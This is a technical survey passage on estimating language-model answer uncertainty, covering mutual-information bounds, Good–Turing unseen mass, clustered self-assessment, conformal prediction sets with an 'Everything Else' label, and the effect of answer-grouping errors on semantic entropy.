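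To calculate the score from a sample, one groups the answers into classes, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and applies the same formula to the observed classes. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) write that the estimator also adds small constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ to the numerator and denominator to avoid division by zero. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues grouped answers by shared words. They tested the score on questions that mostly had one-word answers and used it to decide when the model should decline to answer.

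### Why mutual information is a lower bound

Call the true distribution of answers $P$. The method assumes that, under the truth, seeing one answer does not change the probability of the next, so a pair of answers has probability $P(a)P(b)$. The distance between the model and the truth then splits into three parts:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P \otimes P) = I(Q) + D(Q_1 \,\|\, P) + D(Q_2 \,\|\, P).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $P \otimes P$ is the distribution of two independent answers from $P$. The equation follows from multiplying and dividing by $Q_1(a)Q_2(b)$ inside the logarithm and collecting the terms. None of the three parts can be negative, so the total distance is at least $I(Q)$. This bound is useful because the mutual information $I(Q)$ depends only on the model, while the other two parts depend on the unknown truth.

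A lower bound can be far below the actual distance. If a model always answers 1874 and the truth is 1847, its two answers are independent and the mutual information is zero. All of the error is in the parts that nobody can calculate without knowing the truth. The score therefore misses confident errors, as semantic entropy does.

The independence assumption can also fail. If someone asks for a continent and mentions that Africa is one answer, a helpful respondent may name a different continent. In the example with two answers, switching to the other answer 90% of the time gives the same mutual information, 0.37 nats, as repeating the first one 90% of the time. A model that knows all the valid answers could therefore get a high score by treating the second prompt as a request for a different answer.

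### Where the unseen mass enters

A finite sample leaves out some pairs of answers, and the guarantee for the estimated score has to allow for them. Let $T$ be the set of observed pairs and $U$ the unseen mass, which here means the total probability under $Q$ of all other pairs. Write $Q_T$ for the probabilities of the observed pairs after rescaling them to add up to one, and $R_T$ for the result of doing the same to $Q_1(a)Q_2(b)$. Splitting the mutual information into observed and unseen pairs gives

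$$I(Q) \ge (1-U)\,D(Q_T \,\|\, R_T),$$

because everything dropped from the right-hand side is zero or positive. If the observed pairs give a score of 0.40 and half the probability is unseen, this guarantees a mutual information of only 0.20. Without the factor $1-U$, the score might exceed the quantity it is supposed to bound from below.

The unseen mass $U$ is unknown, and with ten independent draws the general error bounds for Good–Turing allow any value up to one. If it were one, the guaranteed mutual information would be zero. Token probabilities can give a tighter bound for short answers. If the sampled first answers have a total probability of 0.80, and the sampled second answers have a total probability of 0.90 after each of them, the sampled pairs have a total probability of 0.72, so $U$ is at most 0.28.

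This inequality assumes that $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are known. In practice, they are also estimated from the sampled answers, so a complete guarantee must account for errors in those estimates. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a more general limit on lower bounds for Kullback–Leibler divergence, of which mutual information is a special case. If such a bound must hold for every distribution, samples alone cannot guarantee that it is large, even when one of the two distributions is fully known.

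### Later tests of the mutual-information score

The score has done poorly in two later tests, both of which changed the original method. Sharma and David applied it to programs written by language models, grouping programs that behaved the same way. A good uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation with the share of test cases passed. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, with the older model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the score's correlation was −0.22, while their version of semantic entropy reached −0.56. They suggest that the score has little to separate because programming problems are unambiguous.

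Park and Cho tested a simplified version on Llama 3 (8B) with eight pairs of answers per question. With ordinary sampling, the method's mean AUROC over the four question sets was 0.56, only slightly better than chance. Steered sampling raised this to 0.60. On AmbigQA, where many questions have several valid answers and the method should have an advantage, it scored 0.56 with both kinds of sampling. Semantic entropy from sixteen ordinary answers scored 0.70 on AmbigQA, although with a stricter rule for marking answers correct. Park and Cho suggest that grouping errors add noise to the mutual information.

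Researchers have also tried other ways to isolate missing knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also compares the model with an ideal distribution that has no epistemic uncertainty, but does so one token at a time. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses ten answers to judge whether the model's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. As a check, it clarifies each question and samples again. In one comparison with Llama 3 (8B), this lowered the uncertainty by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and by less for those labelled as knowledge gaps. Clarifying the question tests for ambiguity without assuming that repeated answers should be independent.

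### Turning the sample into a multiple-choice question

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, show the model its sampled answers together and ask which one is correct. They generate the answer they want to assess by taking the most likely token at each step, then sample a few more. An entailment judge groups compatible answers, using a looser test than requiring each answer to imply the other. One answer from each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, and the final option is always "None of the above".

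The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the letter of the answer being assessed. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ and $c$ is that letter, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

For example, a model asked where the Eiffel Tower is might answer Paris in several wordings, then Rome and Berlin. The new question offers the three cities and "None of the above" as lettered options. If the model gives the letter for Paris a probability of 0.85, that is its confidence in Paris, regardless of how many sampled answers were Rome.

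Cao and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the mean AUROC over these models with eight extra answers per question. The XSum task is to summarize a text in one sentence.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Spectral count of meanings | 0.869 | 0.791 | 0.664 |
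| True-or-false self-assessment | 0.840 | 0.728 | 0.634 |
| Clustered Self-Assessment | 0.932 | 0.841 | 0.759 |

With only two extra answers, the method scored 0.924 on TriviaQA and 0.837 on Natural Questions, while semantic entropy with sixteen scored 0.862 and 0.786. These gains are much larger than those from the count-based corrections. The comparison with true-or-false self-assessment, which asks the model whether its own answer is true, suggests that seeing alternatives helps. Without grouping, the method's scores fell to 0.895 and 0.761 because different wordings of the same answer split the probability.

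The confidence values were also better calibrated. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-32B, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for true-or-false self-assessment. Reversing the order of the options lowered the AUROC for the largest Gemma model on Natural Questions from 0.821 to 0.797.

### What "None of the above" adds

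Cao and colleagues never test the method without the "None of the above" option, so it is unknown how much that option contributes to these results. It is clearly needed when all the sampled answers agree, because the question would otherwise have a single option, and a model following the instructions would choose it whether or not it would rate the answer as correct. With "None of the above" available, two such questions can get different confidence scores.

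When there are several options, the effect of removing "None of the above" is less obvious. Suppose the model gives the assessed answer a probability of 0.5, another answer 0.2 and "None of the above" 0.3. If removing "None of the above" left the other two in the same proportion, confidence in the assessed answer would rise to 0.71. This would change the AUROC only if the probability of "None of the above" varied enough between questions to change how they rank by confidence.

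The probability a model assigns to "None of the above" is its estimate that every listed answer is wrong. This differs from the unseen mass, which is the chance that the model's next answer would have a new meaning. A model that always answers 1874 has an unseen mass of zero, but it may still give "None of the above" a substantial probability. Conversely, a model asked to name a piece by Beethoven has many answers left to give, even if all those already listed are correct.

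### Uncertainty or the ability to produce alternatives

Steering a model to an answer shows that the model can produce it, which is weak evidence of uncertainty. A model that almost always gives the right year can still write a different one when the method forces a different first digit or penalizes repetition. Suppose it gives 1847 with probability 0.998 and two other years with probability 0.001 each, and a search finds all three. Counting the years equally gives an entropy of 1.10 nats, the same as for a model that gives each year with equal probability. With importance weights, the estimate is about 0.02 nats. The weights therefore provide the evidence of uncertainty, while the search mainly determines which answers are weighted.

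Longer answers provide some further evidence, because the model can return to its original meaning after a forced word, as in the Einstein example. A one-token answer leaves no room for this. The weights also prevent steering from giving very rare answers much influence. If a search produced a year with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, the weighted entropy would rise by only about 0.0001 nats. Ignoring the weight would give the year more influence, but the result would no longer describe how the model normally answers.

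Iterative prompting has no such correction, because the second answer responds to a different prompt. A large change might mean the model lacks knowledge, copies text from the prompt or avoids repetition. The score can still help detect errors if models are more easily influenced when they lack the relevant knowledge, but it does not measure how much probability ordinary sampling missed.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks questions. A direct test of a steered estimate's accuracy would compare the weighted frequencies from a few steered answers with the frequencies in a large ordinary sample, as McCabe and colleagues did with 100 answers for their estimators. If the weighting works, the two sets of frequencies should agree on common meanings, and moderately rare meanings should appear sooner in the steered sample.

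## Prediction sets that allow for an unsampled correct answer

An entropy score ranks questions by how likely the model is to be wrong, but it doesn't give an expected error rate. A prediction set is a list of answers built to contain a correct one on a chosen share of questions, such as 90%. The standard way to build one, conformal prediction, cannot reach that share if the model samples no correct answer on too many questions. Recent methods either add a label for unsampled answers or calculate the lowest achievable error rate.

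### Setting a threshold on questions with known answers

Conformal prediction starts with calibration questions, whose correct answers are already known. Suppose there are 19 of these, and the model answers each one ten times. Each question's score is one minus the share of its sampled answers that are correct, so six correct answers out of ten give 0.4. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 scores. The new score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being no higher than the 18th lowest calibration score.

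That 18th score becomes the threshold. If it is 0.8, the set for a new question includes every meaning class with at least 20% of the sampled answers. For the ten years, the set would contain 1847 and 1848 but not 1846 or 1851. In general, with $n$ calibration questions and a target error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The ranking argument requires only that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from a single source satisfy this. The model can be inaccurate and the score can be crude, although a poor score produces larger sets. (Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets with a correct answer "coverage". It is unrelated to the coverage of a sample, which is one minus the unseen mass, so "success rate" is the clearer name for it.)

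### When no sampled answer is correct

If all ten sampled answers are wrong, the correct answer's share is zero and the question's score is 1. No threshold on the sampled answers can then put a correct answer in the prediction set.

Suppose sampling misses every correct answer on 15% of questions and the target error rate is 10%. Among 1,000 questions, the target allows 100 errors, but 150 sets will contain no correct answer even if every set includes all the sampled answers. A stricter threshold would exclude some of those answers, so it cannot reduce the number of errors.

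Some methods discard calibration questions that have no correct sampled answer. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives ConU, a 2024 method, as an example. On the 1,000 questions, such a method would succeed on 90% of the 850 where sampling found a correct answer, or 765. It would fail on the other 235, so its error rate over all the questions would be 23.5%, more than twice the target.

Another option is to add a label meaning "some other answer" to some of the sets. To reach the target, at least 50 of the 150 failed questions need the label. If we knew which questions had failed, we could add it to just 50 of their sets, or 5% of the total. If we had no idea, we would have to add it at random to a third of all 1,000 sets. The label is therefore much more informative if something about the sample indicates whether it lacks a correct answer.

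### Deciding when to stop asking

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use the unseen mass as this indicator. They call their label "Everything Else" and try to include it as rarely as possible while meeting a target error rate and a limit on the average number of answers per question.

The first part of their method decides how many answers to sample for each question. After $t$ answers, the average unseen mass is $\theta(t) = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^t$, so one more answer lowers it by

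$$\theta(t) - \theta(t+1) = \sum_k p_k^2(1-p_k)^t.$$

This fall gets smaller as $t$ grows. Suppose another answer would lower the unseen mass by 0.03 on one question, while the last answer to a different question lowered it by only 0.01. Sampling one more answer to the first question and one fewer to the second would reduce the average unseen mass without changing the total number of answers. The best allocation is therefore to keep sampling each question until the fall drops below a threshold shared by all questions. Noorani and colleagues choose this threshold on a separate set of calibration questions so that the average number of answers stays within the budget.

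To estimate the fall, they use the number of classes seen exactly twice. A class with probability $p_k$ appears exactly twice in $t+2$ draws with probability $\binom{t+2}{2}p_k^2(1-p_k)^t$. Adding this up over all classes gives the expected number of such classes, which is $\binom{t+2}{2}$ times the fall. Dividing by the binomial coefficient and ignoring the difference between $t$ and $t+2$ gives

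$$\theta(t) - \theta(t+1) \approx \frac{2f_2}{t^2}.$$

Only 1848 appears twice among the ten years, so the estimated fall is $2/100 = 0.02$. The true average for the model with five possible years is 0.015. In tests on two artificial distributions with 100 classes, the estimate varied much less than the difference between successive Good–Turing estimates.

The estimate is zero both when all ten answers agree and when all ten differ, because $f_2$ is zero in both cases. A model that chooses uniformly among 50 meanings often gives ten different answers. One more answer would then lower the unseen mass by about 0.016, but the rule would stop because the estimate is zero. The estimate is also always zero after the first answer, so the rule needs a minimum number of answers, which the printed algorithm lacks. The algorithm also reverses the inequality in the text and the theorem, so it stops when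 the estimated fall is large instead of when it is small.

### When to include "Everything Else"

The second part of the method decides what goes into the set. Noorani and colleagues treat this as a problem of costs and benefits. Including a sampled answer costs 1, because it makes the set longer, and including "Everything Else" costs a much larger amount. The benefit in each case is the probability that the correct answer is covered. The cheapest way to reach the target is to include whatever has the most benefit per unit of cost, which leads to these scores:

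$$S(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - p(y \mid x) & \text{for a sampled answer } y, \\ 2 - \theta & \text{for "Everything Else",} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is the unseen mass. The set contains everything with a score at or below the threshold. Sampled answers always score below 1 and the label never does, so the label enters only after all the sampled answers have.

In practice, the unseen mass comes from Good–Turing. For the sampled answers, the paper prints a related formula that would give 1847 a probability of zero, because no year appears exactly seven times. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues instead scale down the observed frequencies to make room for the unseen mass. The ten years then get these scores:

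| Label | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1848 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1846 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1851 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Everything Else | 0.20 | 1.80 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the prediction set contains two years. At 1.5 it contains all four, and at 1.85 it also includes "Everything Else", a sign to the user that the answer may lie outside the sample.

Calibration works as before, except that a question with no correct sampled answer gets the score of "Everything Else". Suppose again that sampling fails on 150 of 1,000 calibration questions. The other 850 score below 1, so the threshold for a 10% error rate falls about a third of the way up the 150. The prediction sets will then include the "Everything Else" label for roughly the third of failed questions with the highest estimated unseen mass, which is just enough to reach the target. Any other question with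 an equally high estimate will get the label too. If Good–Turing separates failed samples from successful ones well, few sets will include the label unnecessarily.

### What the guarantee requires

If the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, the method's success rate is at least $1-\alpha$. The proof uses the same ranking argument as ordinary conformal prediction. The guarantee does not require accurate estimates of unseen mass, because the calibration questions go through the same procedure and any errors affect their scores too.

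The two optimality results need a much stronger assumption, that the model gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct. The unseen mass equals the chance that the sample lacks the correct answer only under this assumption. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an unseen mass of zero, even though its samples never contain the correct answer. The guarantee still holds for this model, but the label may have to appear in many more sets.

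A prediction set that includes "Everything Else" always counts as a success, even if every answer it names is wrong. A 90% success rate can therefore be uninformative, and the share of sets that include "Everything Else" matters as much as the success rate.

### How often the sets needed the label

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen. Llama 3 8B answered questions about geometric shapes and dates, and Mixtral 8x7B answered arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Neither earlier method has a label for unseen answers, so the researchers added one to both. They also gave their own method the same average number of answers. Each cell in the table shows the success rate, followed by the share of sets that include the label.

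| Questions | Target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 58%, 40% | 68%, 38% | 61%, 7% |
| Dates | 70% | 68%, 32% | 78%, 51% | 71%, 25% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 93%, 70% | 93%, 61% | 95%, 16% |

The advantage was smaller at higher targets. With a 90% target on the shape questions, the label appeared in 76% of the new method's sets and 77% of CLM's. With an 80% target on the date questions, the label appeared in fewer of CLM's sets (41% compared with 47%), but CLM's success rate was only 72%.

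The final version of the paper adds a test of Noorani and colleagues' method on GPT-4o with SimpleQA. This table shows the share of prediction sets that contained the label as they added each part of the method to a baseline that used a fixed number of answers and a simpler threshold.

| Target | Baseline | With the stopping rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 70% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
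| 80% | 48% | 41% | 40% |

At the 60% target, the full method reduced its use of the "Everything Else" label partly by naming more answers, an average of 3.47 per set compared with 0.85 for the baseline. At the 80% target, its sets named an average of 1.70, even though a higher threshold should never remove an answer from a set. According to the first version of the paper, the method drops the named answers once a set contains "Everything Else". The label in such a set has to mean "any answer at all", since one of the dropped answers might be correct.

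### The lowest error rate that sampling allows

Instead of adding a label, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate which targets are achievable. The lowest possible error rate is the rate at which samples contain no correct answer, since even a set with every sampled answer fails on those questions. They estimate this floor from the calibration questions. If $l_i$ is 1 when sampling fails on question $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

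$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i.$$

They then look for the smallest sets that keep the error rate within the target. With $\hat L(\lambda)$ as the share of calibration questions whose sets contain no correct answer at threshold $\lambda$, they choose the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\hat L(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is an error.

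With 150 failures among 1,000 calibration questions, the floor is 15.0%. For a target of 20%, the rule allows up to 199 errors, so the threshold can exclude the correct answer on 49 further questions in exchange for shorter sets. For a target of 10%, no threshold satisfies the condition and there is no guarantee. The user has to accept a higher error rate, sample more answers or use a better model. (The rule actually needs a target of at least 151/1,001, slightly above the printed floor of 150/1,001.)

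Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six question sets, including medical and financial ones, with 20 answers per question. The success rate typically fell short of its target when the target error rate was below the floor, and met or exceeded it otherwise. The scoring method affected the size of the sets but had little effect on the success rate. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which scores answers using a model's internal states, adopts the same floor.

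Drawing more samples lowers the floor, but with diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues measured how often two Llama 3.1 models failed to sample a correct answer on TriviaQA, using an entailment model to grade the answers.

| Answers per question | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 4.5% |

The smaller model cannot reach a 10% error rate even with 20 answers, while the larger one can with five. The lowest achievable error rate also depends on how strictly the researchers mark answers, so lenient marking can make a target look achievable without improving the answers. When they instead counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference passed a threshold, the 8B model's failure rate with five answers was 1.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 13.5% at 0.7.

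### Separating failure to sample from failure to select

Hu and colleagues' method, MiRD, treats an error as having two possible causes. Either sampling produced no correct answer, or it produced one and the threshold excluded it. If $p_{miss}$ is the probability of the first and $p_{sel}$ the probability of the second when a correct answer is present, then

$$P(\text{error}) = p_{miss} + (1-p_{miss})\,p_{sel}.$$

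MiRD estimates $p_{miss}$ from the calibration questions, again adding 1 for the new question, and uses a conformal threshold to keep $p_{sel}$ at or below $\alpha$. The overall error rate is then at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p_{miss}$, so $\alpha$ is a target for selection alone. With 150 sampling failures among 1,000 questions and $\alpha$ at 10%, the estimated bound on the overall error rate is 23.6%. No choice of $\alpha$ can lower that bound to 10%, because the sampling term alone is 15.1%.

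Unlike ConU, MiRD keeps calibration questions on which sampling failed and gives them the maximum score of 1. In the example, the threshold for $\alpha = 10\%$ is the 901st lowest of 1,000 scores. The top 150 scores are all 1, so the threshold is 1 and every sampled answer stays in the set. The real error rate would be about 15%, well below the bound. Whenever sampling fails more often than $\alpha$, MiRD excludes no sampled answers. To get an overall bound of 20%, the user would set $\alpha$ to about 5.8% and still get every sampled answer. Li and colleagues' rule could use the spare 5 percentage points to shorten the sets.

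The stated guarantee for the selection step also assumes that when a new sample contains a correct answer, its score is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. This can't be exactly true if any calibration question has a score of 1, because a correct answer that appears in the sample always scores below 1. Hu and colleagues give a second argument that avoids this problem. ConU's threshold is valid for questions with a correct sampled answer. Adding calibration scores of 1 can only raise the threshold, so MiRD's sets contain everything that ConU's would.

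In tests with eight models on TriviaQA, averaged over 500 random splits of the questions, the overall error rate stayed below the bound. The estimated rate of sampling failure was also very close to the measured rate. For the 8B model with five answers, the estimate was 17.82% and the measured rate was 17.79%.

### A test of the unseen mass as a warning

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tested prediction sets on newer models in November 2026. The main experiment used three models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families on six question sets, with a target success rate of 90%. Each model wrote five clarified versions of a question and answered each version ten times.

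Even with 50 answers per question, only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set reached the target without a label for unseen answers. In 16 of the 18, the success rate equalled the share of questions with a correct sampled answer, so only better samples could have raised it. On SimpleQA, that share was between 21% and 37%. On PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, sampling 50 answers instead of 5 raised the share by only 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points, and the highest share was 57%, for Qwen3-32B.

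Azizi also tested whether the Good–Turing estimate can identify questions with no correct sampled answer. In the table, AUROC measures how well each signal separates these questions from the rest. The averages cover 29 combinations, including those with two larger Qwen3 models.

| Method | AUROC | Sets with the label | Share of those that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi's trained detector | 0.780 | 46% | 57% |
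| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 88% | 37% |
| Noorani and colleagues' set rule | – | 85% | 38% |

The Good–Turing estimate was only slightly better than chance, and the set rule based on it added the label to most sets. If the label counts as correct when it was needed, the rule succeeded 98.7% of the time, far above the target. Repeated wrong answers may explain some of this. When a model keeps repeating the same wrong answers, the sample has no singletons, so the estimated unseen mass is zero and the label's score is 2, the highest possible. If this happens on more than 10% of calibration questions, the threshold for a 90% target rises to 2 and every set gets the label.

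This result suggests that the unseen mass is a weak warning when a model often fails to produce the correct answer, which is when users most need one. It does not contradict Noorani and colleagues' experiments, most of which had lower targets or a model that was more often correct. It also leaves out their stopping rule, since every question had 50 answers.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

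A 90% success rate is an average over questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are easy, with a success rate of 98%, and the other 100 are hard, with a success rate of 18%. That gives $882 + 18 = 900$ successes, so the guarantee holds, even though the sets for hard questions usually contain no correct answer. A user who sees one set can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of containing a correct answer.

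The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration questions. With 19 calibration questions and a 10% target error rate, the threshold's success rate varies between calibration sets, with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, assuming no two scores are equal. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.01. Some methods use an upper confidence bound to limit the chance of an unlucky calibration set, but Hu and colleagues found that such bounds on sampling failure were looser than their own average bound.

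Azizi tried to make the guarantee more specific by predicting, from the question alone, whether sampling would find a correct answer. Calibrating only on questions with a favourable prediction gives a success rate between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$ for new questions of that kind, where $\rho$ is the share of them on which sampling fails anyway. In the experiments, the average success rate was 74% for these questions and 65% for all questions, both below the 90% target. Sampling often found no correct answer, even for many questions with a favourable prediction, and this limits the overall rate.

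All these guarantees depend on calibration questions that resemble the ones users ask. If the share of hard questions in the example rose from 10% to 50% after calibration, the success rate would fall from 90% to 58%, and the change would not be visible in the sets. Switching to another model or changing the temperature can have a similar effect, because the threshold was calibrated on samples unlike the new ones. Checking for these problems requires testing the sets on new questions with known answers.

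## How errors in grouping answers distort the estimates

Good–Turing and the corrections based on it rely on singletons. But a singleton can be either a rare answer or a paraphrase that the entailment judge failed to group with a common answer. The formulas count both as evidence of unseen meanings.

### What one wrong verdict does to the ten years

Suppose one of the six answers that say 1847 includes an extra detail, and the judge does not group it with the others. The sample then appears to have five classes and three singletons. The estimated unseen mass rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the estimated number of meanings rises from 5 to $5 \times 10/7 \approx 7.1$. The table shows the effect of this and three other mistakes, with entropies in nats.

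| Grouping | Class counts | Unseen mass | Number of meanings | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| One 1847 split off | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| The two 1848s separated | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| 1846 and 1851 merged | 6, 2, 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 1851 merged into 1847 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

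Separating the two 1848 answers doubles the estimated unseen mass because one unrecognized paraphrase creates two singletons. Merging the two rare years removes both singletons, so the estimate falls to zero.

The order of the answers can matter too. Grouping software usually takes them one at a time and adds each to an existing class if it matches. Suppose it compares each new answer only with the first member of each class, and the judge wrongly matches the first 1848 answer to 1847. If the judge then correctly distinguishes the second 1848 answer from 1847, that answer starts its own class. The counts become 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the false merge raises the estimated unseen mass to 0.3.

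### Why a grouping error can cancel or outweigh the plug-in bias

False splits raise the entropy, while the plug-in estimate tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false splits could make the final estimate too high, but they did not test other ways of grouping the answers. In the running example, one false split raises the plug-in estimate to 1.36 nats, almost exactly the true value of 1.37 for a model with five possible years. The Chao–Shen correction then raises it to 1.81, much further from the true value.

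Collecting more answers reduces the plug-in bias but not the judge's error rate. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and the judge fails to match 6% of its wordings to anything else. A hundred answers would contain about six false singletons, and the estimate would be 7.4 meanings when there is only one. These errors also affect tests that use 100 answers as the reference. If the same judge groups both samples, an estimate can be close to the reference while both are wrong.

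### How often judges make these mistakes

McCabe and colleagues compared how two judges and a human annotator grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers to their POTATO questions. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each judge agreed with the annotator.

| Judge | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, not shown the question | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown the question | 84% | 80% |

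When the annotator found only one meaning, any pair of answers that a model puts in different classes is a false split. DeBERTaV3, which McCabe and colleagues used in their main experiments, split 11% of these pairs, about the rate expected if 6% of answers fell outside the main class. If that 6% were the same for every question, nearly half of all samples of ten answers would contain at least one such answer and get a positive entropy, although the true value is zero.

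False merges also occur. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which judges based on large language models grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were false splits between wordy refusals to answer.

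Extra detail is a common cause of false splits. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a model asked for the capital of Australia nearly always named Canberra but sometimes added invented facts. A short answer does not imply those additions, so the two-way entailment test put answers that agreed on Canberra into separate groups, and the entropy approached its maximum. Extracting a brief answer before grouping fixed the problem. Attaching the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, made the grouping worse with this judge, which then failed to match even nearly identical answers.

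### Estimating entropy without grouping the answers

If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them without finding out which verdicts are wrong. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, analyse the following model. Each of $n$ answers has a hidden meaning, drawn independently from at most $K$ possible meanings with probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. A judge compares every pair and reports a match with probability

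$$q + \Delta \text{ if the meanings are the same}, \qquad q \text{ if they differ}.$$

Here $q$ is the false-match rate, and $\Delta$ measures how well the judge distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones. A perfect judge has $q=0$ and $\Delta=1$, and a useless one has $\Delta=0$.

Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge reports a match between answers $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The corrected verdict

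$$X_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}-q}{\Delta}$$

averages 1 for matching pairs and 0 for different ones. The ten years form 45 pairs, of which 16 match. A judge that recognizes 90% of matches and wrongly matches 5% of other pairs would report 15.85 matches on average. Subtracting 5% from this share and dividing by 0.85 gives 16 out of 45 again.

The average of $X_{ij}$ over all pairs estimates the chance that two answers share a meaning, $\sum_c \theta_c^2$. The product $X_{12}X_{23}$ does the same for three answers, and longer products work for larger sets. The chances for sets of 2 to $K$ answers determine the $K$ probabilities $\theta_c$, and therefore the entropy, so the method doesn't have to decide which answers belong together.

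*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) also allows for random judge errors but still groups the answers. Its method finds the groups from all the verdicts together, so one missed match doesn't necessarily create a new group. The method requires the number of groups in advance. Its proof also assumes that no group is too small compared with the average, but Good–Turing relies on those small groups.

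### How rare meanings slow the minimax rate

An estimator's worst-case error is its largest mean squared error over all distributions of meanings. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. The minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as the sample grows, ignoring constant factors.

Yu and Liu study very weak judges, for which $\Delta$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each answer's comparisons then contain too little information to identify its meaning, but the entropy can still be estimated if

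$$N = n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$$

is large. The rate depends on how many meanings can be rare, which here means having a probability below a fixed threshold.

| Meanings that can be rare | Order of the worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| None | $1/N$ |
| One | $(\log N)^2/N$ |
| $s$, where $s \geq 2$ | $N^{-1/s}$ |

With a perfect judge, the rate for a fixed number of meanings is $1/n$.

Rare meanings slow the rate because entropy is very sensitive to small probabilities, while the averages are not. Suppose $s$ meanings have probabilities of about $\varepsilon$. Changing these probabilities can move the entropy by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ while leaving the averages for fewer than $K$ answers the same and moving the average for $K$ answers only in proportion to $\varepsilon^s$. With four rare meanings and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing the entropy by about 0.1 would move the average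 for $K$ answers by only about 0.0001.

Suppose the judge labels 51% of matching pairs and 50% of different pairs as matches, so $\Delta$ is 0.01. $N$ then reaches 1 at about 460 answers with three possible meanings and about 1,600 with five. The worst-case error starts to fall only well beyond these numbers. From there, with five meanings, halving the typical error takes about 1.3 times as many answers if no meaning is rare, but three times as many if four meanings are rare.

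### When the judge's accuracy depends on the meaning

A judge may recognize paraphrases of short answers more reliably than paraphrases of long ones. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta w_c$ for two answers that both have meaning $c$. It shows that unequal values of $w_c$ almost always slow the minimax rate, even when the values are known and the judge is at least as accurate on every meaning as a judge whose $w_c$ is the same for all meanings. Knowing the values doesn't help correct an individual verdict, because nobody knows which meanings the two answers have.

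One of their examples has three meanings with $w = (1, 2, 4)$. Two sets of probabilities, about (0.51, 0.45, 0.04) and about (0.63, 0.13, 0.24), give the same averages for groups of two, three and four answers. Their entropies are 0.84 and 0.90 nats, and distinguishing the two sets requires the average for groups of five.

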